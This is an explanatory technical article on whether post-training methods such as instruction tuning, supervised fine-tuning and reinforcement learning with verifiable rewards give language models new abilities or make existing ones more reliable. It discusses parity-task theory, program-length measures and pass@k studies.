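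Hewitt and colleagues tested for this ability directly in the base model. They checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to an instruction's correct answer than to the answer to some other instruction. Llama 2 7B ranked the correct answer higher 80.4% of the time before any tuning and 77.4% after instruction tuning. Short wrong answers may have lowered both figures, since an answer can be more probable merely because it has fewer tokens. The base model could therefore already match answers to requests. It failed as an assistant because it gave some other kind of text, such as a further question, a higher probability than either answer.

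Training a base model on a single narrow kind of answer can also get it to respond to general requests. After training on 1,000 school mathematics problems, Llama 2 won 23.7% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned model on general requests, and after training on poems it won 22.9%. Training on chess games didn't help, because the model then answered almost everything with a chess game. Models that won more than 10% of comparisons usually gave reasonable responses, though not always correct ones. For example, one wrote that Georgia was named after "the King of Georgia" when asked how US states got their names.

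Finally, Hewitt and colleagues replaced training with three handwritten rules. The rules make the end of the answer more likely as it grows longer, discourage repeated tokens and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. The probability of the next token w after the text x becomes proportional to

p_base(w | x) · exp( r(w, x) )

where r is the sum of the scores that the rules give to w. A score of +4 multiplies a token's weight by e⁴, or about 55. The formula has the same form as the optimum of the RLHF objective, except that it works on one token at a time and a person wrote the reward by hand. With these rules the base model won 24.4% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned one. That is still a clear defeat, but the rules contain no information about recipes, history or any other subject, so everything useful in the answers came from the base model.

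Developers now often include examples of instruction-following in pretraining data, but these don't seem to explain the results, which were similar for a version of OLMo whose developers had not deliberately included any. That model may still have learned from instructions and answers that occur naturally on the web, though learning from those is part of ordinary next-token prediction.

### Skills that keep improving with more examples

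The strongest evidence against a purely superficial effect comes from tasks with right and wrong answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that take several steps. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples D:

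score ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, for instance, sixteen times as many examples would double the score. No such law can hold indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Llama 3 8B's formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while its reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling.

They also compared training on two different sets of 1,000 examples. Llama 3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, after training on the LIMA data and 46.5% after training on mathematics problems. Yet when GPT-4o was asked which answers were better, it chose the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's 0.24%. An evaluation based only on these preferences would have made the LIMA data look sufficient for mathematics too.

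In another experiment, they tested Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its training data ended. One question asked for the father of the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. To answer, the model had to combine the news that the artist was Miley Cyrus with something it might already know, that her father is Billy Ray Cyrus. With the relevant news item in the prompt, the base model answered 34% of such questions correctly, while a version first fine-tuned on older multi-step questions answered 71%. Fine-tuning on the LIMA data instead gave 48%, so learning to answer questions in general explains some, but not most, of the gain.

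These results show that a handful of examples is not always enough. They don't establish where the skill came from, because they measure how reliably a model succeeds, not the range of what it can do. Summarizing this work later in *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, Raghavendra writes that many abilities of base models are hidden and hard to use, which makes it difficult to say whether a model has learned them at all.

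In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis because he thinks post-training changes far more than style. He still believes that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, since a team can make the car much faster over a season without replacing the chassis. On this view, large gains after pretraining are not evidence that the ability is new.

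### Measuring access by the length of a program

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring help in different units. A thousand examples, a prompt and a set of new weights are hard to compare. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, convert them all to bits. A task consists of inputs, such as mathematics problems, and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its complexity for a given model is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with that model's help:

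C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

where T is the task, δ the chosen score, θ the model's weights and P a program. The weights themselves are free, as are standard software libraries. The program has to contain everything else. The hypothesis then becomes a claim that short programs are enough for many tasks that would need very long ones without the model.

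The simplest kind of program for solving school mathematics problems loads the model, places two solved problems before each new one and returns the model's answer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' code for this takes up 3,704 bits, or 463 bytes. The program must also contain the solved problems, which it can store in compressed form by using the model's predictions. Each token then takes up as many bits as its surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token with a probability of one half takes up one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes up about ten. If the two solved problems have 300 tokens and average one bit per token, the whole program is about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte.

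Other programs contain either finished weights or training examples, which they use to fine-tune the model before answering. The table gives rough sizes, again assuming one bit per token and 16 bits per weight.

| What the program adds to the model | Approximate length |
|---|---|
| Two solved problems in the prompt | 0.5 kilobytes |
| 1,000 solved problems of 150 tokens each, for fine-tuning | 19 kilobytes |
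| An adapter (a small set of extra weights) with a million numbers | 2 megabytes |
| A complete new set of weights for a three-billion-parameter model | 6 gigabytes |

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried programs of all these kinds on GSM8K, on English-to-French translation and on IFEval, which tests instructions that software can check, such as writing only in lower case. With almost no help, the three pretrained models they used scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Most of the shortest programs were prompting programs, and if this one was too, its examples took up only 654 bits, or 82 bytes. A similarly short program raised the translation score of Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU. The best IFEval scores required programs of a little over a megabyte.

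These lengths are upper bounds, since no general procedure can find the shortest program. They also partly address the argument of Raghavendra and colleagues, because the definition includes the target score. A short program can reach a good score while a better score takes much more information, so rising scores are compatible with access through a short program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't say how short a program must be to count as superficial.

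### Before and after post-training

The same measure can show what post-training changes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get Olmo 3 7B to only 1.1% on GSM8K when they started from random weights. Starting from the pretrained model, they reached 67.6% with a program of about 0.6 megabytes, and the best IFEval score took about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, needed 6.2 gigabytes for its best GSM8K score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved any of these scores, and the paper concludes that less than a kilobyte is needed. Post-training therefore shortened the program needed for GSM8K by a factor of about 500 for Olmo 3 and several million for SmolLM3.

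The SmolLM3 figure is less informative than it looks. As the table shows, 6 gigabytes is enough to store a complete new set of weights, so the program in effect replaced the model. A program of that length could have contained the post-trained SmolLM3, which scores 82.8%, but the best score Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached from the base model was 58.4%. Their search evidently missed much better programs of the same length, and perhaps much shorter ones too.

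The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training data included material for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained weights already contained some of what a program had to supply before. SmolLM3's starting point also appears to be the end of its first pretraining stage, and it then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training proper. Some of the reduction in what a program had to supply may therefore come from next-token prediction. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested only the final post-trained models, so their result doesn't show how much SFT, preference training and RLVR each contributed.

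*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing two objectives. The researchers froze the weights of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with about seven billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which control fixed changes to those weights. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%, while SFT with the same 13 numbers raised it to 83%. Some of the gain may come from format, since the same model scored 88.2% without training in a different test set-up. But across six mathematics tests, some much harder, training 13 numbers still gave two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights.

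SFT can reach the same scores as reinforcement learning, but it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because SFT has to fit every word of the example answers, including wording that has nothing to do with solving the problem. Reinforcement learning gets at most one bit per attempt, right or wrong, but all of it concerns the task. In this experiment, then, reinforcement learning needed a smaller change to the model but did not produce a capability that next-token prediction couldn't.

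### Whether cheaper access is a new capability

When the program is short, there is a very strong case that the added training did not create the capability. Eighty-two bytes can't hold the rules of arithmetic, a knowledge of English and a method for solving word problems. If adding them takes a model from under 30% to over 70%, the model must already have contained nearly everything it needed. The same reasoning applies to answering a question instead of continuing it, a habit Hewitt and colleagues partly produced with three rules.

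The argument that added training gives a model new capabilities starts from the fact that any network can do any task with unlimited help. A program long enough to contain a finished model will solve the task even if the network it was given has random weights. So the claim that "the model could already do it" is meaningful only if the help allowed is limited. Training that cuts the help needed from several megabytes to a kilobyte can bring an ability from outside any sensible limit to inside it. A person can type a kilobyte, but would need training data and computers to produce several megabytes of weights.

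A short program can also be hard to find, and its length doesn't measure that difficulty. The 26 bytes in the Qwen experiment have 2²⁰⁸ possible settings, far too many to try, and Morris and colleagues found good ones only by training on thousands of problems. Someone without the means to train a model could use the ability only after they had done so. But the training would have failed if the rest of the model couldn't already do most of what the problems require, so this is a better argument for calling the access new than for calling the ability new.

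On the evidence so far, a prompt or a few hundred examples supply most of what turns a base model into a conversational assistant, so "new capability" is the wrong name for it. The term is more reasonable for skills such as multi-step reasoning that keep improving over thousands of examples, at least until someone finds a short program that does as well. However, most of the evidence that these skills are new capabilities comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from a second objective.

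## A small task that next-token prediction fails and reinforcement learning completes

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies what reinforcement learning adds to next-token prediction, using a task simple enough to analyse by hand. Next-token prediction fails on the task, but reinforcement learning applied afterwards succeeds within a few updates.

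The input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product, known as the parity. The parity is +1 if the number of −1s is even and −1 if that number is odd. Each training example has either a long solution, which lists the running product after each bit, or a short one, which gives only the answer. For the bits +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the long solution is +1, −1, +1, +1, −1 and the short one is −1. Both finish with a token that marks the end. A share p of the examples have long solutions, and the interesting case is when p is small. Tsilivis and colleagues think web text is like this, with careful worked solutions being rare.

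### Why the short answers are hard to learn

Flipping any one of the 50 bits flips the answer, so a model that uses only 49 of them does no better than one that uses none. Gradient training builds on partial successes, and this task offers none. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a noisy form of gradient descent fails to teach a network with one hidden layer any fixed parity above some minimal size, including the product of all the bits. Even a shallow transformer is big enough to represent the function, but training would need an enormous number of examples to find it.

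In a long solution, each token is the previous token times one new bit, so the model only has to multiply two numbers and keep its place in the list. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a much stronger guarantee for learning parity with these intermediate steps than without them.

Models trained on such steps also depend on them. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), models trained on long solutions were always right on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, but fell to chance when the researchers erased the steps before the answer. Models can still learn to give the parity without writing any steps, as 15 of 18 did when training supplied targets in addition to the final answer.

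### Sampled answers and most likely answers

Suppose a model has learned the long solutions perfectly and can only guess at the short ones. The next-token loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, so it writes a long solution with probability p. If we sample its answers, its accuracy is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · ½ = (1 + p)/2

With p = 0.25, that is 62.5%.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives a different result. A long solution begins with the first bit, x₁, and a short answer equals x₁ half the time. The first token is therefore x₁ with probability p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2, which is more than half, so the model writes x₁.

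It must then continue or stop. Long solutions account for p of the (1 + p)/2 probability of starting with x₁, and short answers that happen to match account for the rest. So

P(continue) = 2p/(1 + p)

P(stop) = (1 − p)/(1 + p)

Continuing is more probable than stopping only if 2p is greater than 1 − p, that is, if p is above 1/3. With p = 0.25, the probabilities are 0.40 for continuing and 0.60 for stopping. Under greedy decoding, the model therefore stops and gives the first bit as its answer. This answer is right half the time, which is no better than chance, although the model can solve the problem properly in a quarter of its samples.

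### What the reward changes

The simplest algorithm that Tsilivis and colleagues used is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model answers many problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, the model trains on the rest with the ordinary next-token loss, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers with p = 0.25. All 250 long answers are right, and so are 375 of the 750 short ones. Long answers therefore make up 250/625, or 0.40, of the answers kept. If the model learns to match this new mixture, the next round starts with p = 0.40.

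| Rounds of STaR | Long share | Odds of long to short | Sampled accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 : 3 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 2 : 3 | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 4 : 3 | 79% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 8 : 3 | 86% | 100% |

The odds of a long answer double each round because the checker keeps every long answer and half of the short ones. This is a simple case of the reweighting described for InstructGPT. A single round takes the share of long answers past 1/3, and greedy accuracy jumps from chance to perfect. Even if only one solution in a thousand were long at the start, nine rounds would be enough to pass that threshold.

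### The experiments

Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 50-bit problems. With p = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still at chance after 50,000 updates on 256 sequences each, or nearly 13 million in total. With p = 0.75, the models soon learned the task from next-token prediction alone. Sampled accuracy settled at (1 + p)/2, as predicted. In runs on 25-bit problems, the threshold for greedy decoding was about p = 1/3.

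Switching the failing models to reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from chance to 100% after a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining. The answers grew from one token to 50. The result held for STaR and for two other algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, which learn from wrong answers as well as right ones. The main exception was STaR, which was unstable with a high sampling temperature and a reward for the final answer only.

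When the switch to reinforcement learning came too early, answers grew longer but the model might still fail, presumably because it had not yet learned the steps. With p = 0.05, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 pretraining updates and succeeded more often after 50,000.

On shorter inputs, next-token prediction alone sometimes succeeded. Some models eventually learned to give the bare parity of 11 or 12 bits, though at 12 bits only one run in three did so within 100,000 updates. The advantage of adding reinforcement learning, measured in training sequences, seemed to grow exponentially with the number of bits. The two methods therefore differ in how much data they need, and a model trained only on prediction could in principle learn the task.

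### The two theorems

Tsilivis and colleagues proved versions of these results for a simpler model, a series of linear predictors. Their first theorem is that after a number of pretraining updates that grows only polynomially with d, the model writes a correct long solution with probability close to p and a correct short one with probability close to (1 − p)/2. Under greedy decoding, it gives the first bit and stops if p is below 1/3 and solves every problem if p is above 1/3.

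The second theorem covers the case where such a model, with p below 1/3, is trained with STaR and a checker that inspects the whole solution. The long share follows the doubling rule, and the model solves every problem under greedy decoding after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. The total training needed stays polynomial in d as long as p does not shrink exponentially as d grows.

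In the first theorem, the predictor for the first token is linear in the bits, so it can't represent their product, and no amount of data would teach it the short answers. This doesn't prove that transformers must fail. The claim that transformers need too much data to learn the short answers rests on the experiments and on hardness results like Shoshani and Shamir's.

### Multiplication and school mathematics

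Parity is an unusual task, so Tsilivis and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models from scratch to multiply numbers. A share p of the examples included every step of long multiplication. When p was small, greedy accuracy stayed near zero, while sampled accuracy in some runs jumped to about p. Reinforcement learning then raised greedy accuracy on five-digit numbers from near zero to nearly 100%. On seven-digit numbers with p = 0.1, the models never learned the long solutions, and reinforcement learning failed too.

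The greedy threshold for multiplication was close to 1/2 instead of 1/3, probably because of the format. A short answer opens with a special marker, so the first token determines the form of the answer, and greedy decoding picks the more common form. Reward should also work faster on multiplication than on parity, because a blind guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right only about once in ten billion tries. One round of filtering would therefore remove practically all the short answers.

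For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 3B base model on half of the GSM8K training problems and kept the worked solution in only 5% of the examples. Accuracy levelled off below that of a model fine-tuned with all the worked solutions. Reinforcement learning on the other half quickly raised accuracy to that model's level, even when it started after a single pass of fine-tuning.

At the first step of reinforcement learning, the model tried a question about a girl's age 32 times. Nearly all the attempts gave a number with no real working, and the one correct answer followed the words "could not solve the problem". After about 120 steps, most answers to such questions were full solutions in the style of the rare worked examples.

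Later in training, the model became more accurate than the one fine-tuned on all the worked solutions, and its answers stopped resembling the fine-tuning data. Tsilivis and colleagues think the model was then drawing on its pretraining. Results on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, were similar but less clear. The Llama models in that experiment had already been instruction-tuned and had probably trained heavily on MATH.

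### Why answers grow longer under reinforcement learning

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and the model's answers grew longer as training went on. DeepSeek linked this to more advanced problem-solving. The parity task suggests a simpler explanation. If a model's long answers are right more often than its short ones, rewarding correct answers makes long ones more common. This can happen even though a transformer can represent parity without writing any steps, because the long answers are the ones the model has managed to learn.

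The final length of the answers should then depend on what the model can already do. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this on 15-bit problems by adding medium-length solutions that skip about half of the steps. These are harder to learn than long solutions but easier than bare answers. When reinforcement learning began after 5,000 updates, the model produced almost only long solutions. When it began after 50,000, the model had also learned the medium solutions and produced both. Adding a length penalty at this later point gave an accurate model with shorter answers, but adding it at the earlier point made training fail.

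A rival explanation is that the loss function makes wrong answers longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that GRPO divides the loss on each answer by its number of tokens. Each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens therefore gets a hundredth of the penalty, and each token in one of 1,000 tokens gets a thousandth. Because training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, wrong answers tend to get longer. Removing the division stopped this. They also found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, and that more frequent self-reflection afterwards didn't necessarily make answers more accurate. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

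This bias can't explain the parity result. STaR discards wrong answers, but it also reached 100% on 50-bit problems, which in practice requires long solutions. In large models, both causes could operate. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) separates changes in length driven by reward from those built into the loss, and shows that the data also matters. A vision-language model's answers grew longer when it trained on two datasets together and became much shorter when it trained on only one of them.

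Reinforcement learning does not always lengthen answers. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), answers to mathematics problems were between 433 and 557 tokens long after training, close to the base model's 466. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that the median answer length fell during training in two models.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. Yang compared 20 released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, and concluded that training moves answers towards the length that earns the most reward within the token limit. An unfinished answer earns no reward, so a tight limit teaches a model that writes long answers to shorten them, while a generous limit can teach it to write more. The parity account already implies that reward favours the lengths at which a model is most often right, and a token limit changes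 which lengths those are.

### Is the ability new?

The two recipes produce very different results from the same training text. But the reward added no information about parity, because every example, long or short, already included the right answer. STaR kept the same loss and changed the mix of solutions the model learned from. If 40% of the solutions in the original data set had been long, greedy decoding would have worked without reinforcement learning.

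The gain clearly passes the test of reliability, with greedy accuracy rising from 50% to 100%.

Reach is harder to judge, because pass@k is as unhelpful here as it was on the yes-or-no questions about implicature. We can instead count how many samples it takes to get a complete long solution. With p = 0.25, the chance of getting at least one in 16 samples is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%, so reinforcement learning only sharpened what the model could already do. When long solutions are rarer, the conclusion depends on how many samples we draw. If one solution in 125,000 were long, 256 samples would have about a 0.2% chance of including one, but by the doubling rule 16 rounds of STaR would make long solutions the greedy choice. If we compared the model before and after training at 256 samples, we would then count the gain as expansion, although the model could already write long solutions before those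 rounds.

Before reinforcement learning, the model needed very little help to solve the task. At p = 0.25, a single rule forbidding it to stop after its first token should give perfect greedy accuracy, because that token is already the correct first step and only long solutions continue from there.

The evidence suggests that the model learned in pretraining to multiply the running product by the next bit, and that the reward changed how often it continued the calculation. Tsilivis and colleagues didn't examine the networks' internals, but the failures after an early switch to reinforcement learning fit this interpretation.

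Sampling answers can also fail to reveal an ability. In one variation, Tsilivis and colleagues added errors to the training text, with a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. At that rate, a 50-step solution would have no mistakes only about 0.5% of the time. The pretrained models' answers seemed no better than chance even when sampled, yet reinforcement learning with some settings produced models that solved the task. The pretrained models had learned the individual steps but rarely completed a whole solution without a mistake.

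*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that reinforcement learning can lead a simplified transformer to a step-by-step method without worked solutions to copy. The model is given two chains of linked points and a starting point, and has to name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can always answer this in one step. When rewarded only for the final answer, the model learned to follow the chain link by link.

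Reinforcement learning succeeds on this task only if the model has some competence at the start and training includes enough easy problems, in which the starting point is close to the end. Without the easy problems, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a similar failure on a sequence of linked parities. Supervised fine-tuning did not teach the model the individual steps, so a fully correct answer was exponentially rare and reinforcement learning had almost nothing to reward.

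## Mathematics and code: whether reinforcement learning adds solutions or only makes known ones more frequent

In the parity task, reinforcement learning increased how often a model wrote a kind of solution it could already produce. With ordinary mathematics and programming problems, nobody knows beforehand which solutions a base model can produce, so researchers have to sample many answers from the model before and after training and compare which problems each version solves.

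In a large-scale study, Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as developers currently practise it, makes known solutions more frequent and adds no new ones. The study won a best paper runner-up award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Other groups have since found cases where reinforcement learning seems to expand what a model can solve.

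### Pass@k curves that cross

In their main comparison, Yue and colleagues tested four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) against versions that another team had trained with RLVR on mathematics problems. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME24, a set of 30 hard competition problems. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the hardest. Both versions got the same prompt without worked examples, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage, since they often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

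The trained models did better on every benchmark on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. The same happened in programming and in mathematics problems with images, although the starting models there had already been through instruction tuning.

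An example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem with probability 0.5 and a hard one with probability 0.01. After training, it solves the easy one with probability 0.99 and never solves the hard one.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
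| 16 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

Training nearly doubles the first-attempt score, but the base model scores higher when each model gets five or more attempts. The curves can cross even if the trained model can still sometimes solve the hard problem. If its chance of solving that problem fell from 0.01 to 0.002, its pass@256 across the two problems would be 0.70, still well below the base model's 0.96. With several thousand attempts, both models would almost certainly solve both problems.

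Yue and colleagues also list which problems each version solved. On AIME24, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model solved one problem that the base model had missed, but missed four that the base model had solved.

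They then used perplexity to check whether the base model would plausibly have written the trained model's solutions. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens of an answer, where p is the probability the model gives each token. On the two AIME24 problems they examined, the base model gave the trained model's answers about the same perplexity as its own more typical answers. This is limited evidence because perplexity averages over all tokens. One decisive token with a probability of one in a million would raise the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%.

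Supervised fine-tuning did better than RLVR on this test. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions written by its much stronger model DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The resulting model's pass@k curve was well above the base model's at every k. Since distillation uses the ordinary next-token loss, the improvement came from new text rather than a second objective. But DeepSeek had trained DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't show where DeepSeek-R1's own abilities came from.

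### Lucky answers, easy tests and short runs

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions that reached the right answer on problems a model solved less than 5% of the time. On school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME24, they first removed problems whose answers the base model could occasionally guess without showing working. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six hard problems, with a seventh left out as ambiguous, and the trained model for four of six.

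Even a careful reader can miss a lucky answer, though. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is for a problem about how many of a town's 900 residents own all four kinds of object. The model sets up the right equation, but then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and gives 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, and it gets the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, so the model was not guessing blindly, but it would have failed if it had made only one of the mistakes.

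Another objection is that base models can already solve nearly all the problems in some of the tests. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen base model solves 96.2% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 3.8 points. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a model on tasks it couldn't already do. In a summary of that work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k results hold only where the base model already succeeds fairly often.

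Training length also matters. In a controlled run, Yue and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 2,000 harder problems and tested it on 821 others of the same kind.

| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
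| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 updates are a clear case of sharpening, since first-attempt success more than doubled while pass@256 hardly changed. Five other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, with pass@256 on new problems between 67.0% and 69.7% after training. The fall in pass@256 came mostly later, when first-attempt success rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new ones. The model seems to have been overfitting to the 2,000 training problems, so the later decline may partly reflect a small training set.

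The amount of sampling helps explain why reach did not grow. Each update used eight answers to each of 128 problems, so 450 updates used about 460,000 answers, or 230 per training problem. This is close to the 256 answers per problem used in the pass@256 test, so training could find much rarer solutions only if what the model learned on one problem helped with another.

Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of eight slightly raised success at large k, but the base model still came out ahead. Adding a small KL penalty left first-attempt success about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The trained model's answers were less varied than the base model's. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were equally varied, but this did not close the gap.

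Much longer training runs may give different results. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL, the company's 2025 method for prolonged training, expanded the range of problems its models could solve. But after thousands of updates, the gains faded and performance sometimes got worse. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger runs could overtake the base model.

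Sharpening also follows partly from what developers choose to reward. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, point out that the usual objective values a rise in success from 0.9 to 1 as much as one from 0 to 0.1, although the first is often far easier to achieve. Suppose developers instead reward the model for solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If p is its chance on one attempt, the benefit of a small increase in p is the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is

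k(1 − p)^(k−1)

With k = 8, this factor is 5.6 at p = 0.05 but 0.06 at p = 0.5, so the objective gives the most weight to hard problems. Matrenok and colleagues prove that multiplying the ordinary reward by this factor, with p set to the success rate of the best possible model, leads to the same optimum. In their experiments on mathematics and code, the choice of k controlled how much the model sharpened. They caution that better results at large k don't prove that a model has found new reasoning strategies.

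### Combining skills the model already has

To avoid uncertainty about what a model learned in pretraining, Yuan and colleagues invented a set of functions that change strings of text. For example, if f reverses a string and g repeats its last letter, f turns "cat" into "tac", and g turns that into "tacc". They first taught a model the individual functions, then trained it with reinforcement learning to predict the result of applying one function after another. The model learned to combine functions in pairings it had not seen in training, and then to chain more than two.

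The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results, so the model's ability to solve new problems came from the second objective. However, Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

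Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, reached the opposite result on that last point and explained it with simple probability. If a problem takes M steps and the model gets each right independently with probability p, it solves the whole problem with probability

P = p^M

If a problem takes five steps and a model has an independent probability p = 0.3 of getting each one right, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises p to 0.7, a little more than double, that chance rises about 70-fold to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17.

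Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of calculation. In one, a state is three letters, and combining two states means adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as zero and starting again after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for 100 updates on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% had a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards, and the average success rate on that 22.6% was about 60%.

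Wang and colleagues regard this as a new capability because they count a problem as beyond a model if it fails all 128 attempts. But that classification depends heavily on the number of attempts. At the success rate of 0.0024 in their five-step example, a model has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. If more attempts were allowed, training would count only as having made an existing ability more reliable. The models' average reward on single steps also started near zero and rose quickly, so some of the improvement may come from learning the required answer format.

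The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single-step operations they had done well before, though this mostly did not happen with the Qwen models. The training objective is the average reward, so a large gain on weak skills can outweigh a loss on strong ones.

In most other experiments, training on separate skills was not enough for models to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately often solved more than 69% of problems using either skill, but failed in almost all cases when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on separate skills transferred poorly to combined tasks, while training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

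These results make sense if connecting steps is a separate skill from performing them. If a model tries the right sequence of steps with probability c, its chance of solving the problem is closer to c · p^M than to p^M. Wang and colleagues' problems list every operation in order, and nearly all their models were already instruction-tuned, so c may have been high from the start. A hard mathematics problem doesn't list the operations, so a model can perform each step perfectly and still have a c close to zero.

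Experiments have given conflicting results on whether reinforcement learning can teach this connecting skill from nothing. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of calculations over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When supervised fine-tuning included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, it produced no improvement, even though the model could do each part. The paper describes this result as "in tension" with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. A possible explanation is that pretraining on a lot of code includes many examples of functions applied to the results of other functions, so the model starts with some ability to chain them.

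Once a model can combine steps, reinforcement learning can often extend the skill to longer problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% of those with six, when allowed 32 attempts at each. Success depended on how the operations in a solution fitted together, and the main obstacle appeared to be looking ahead to later steps.

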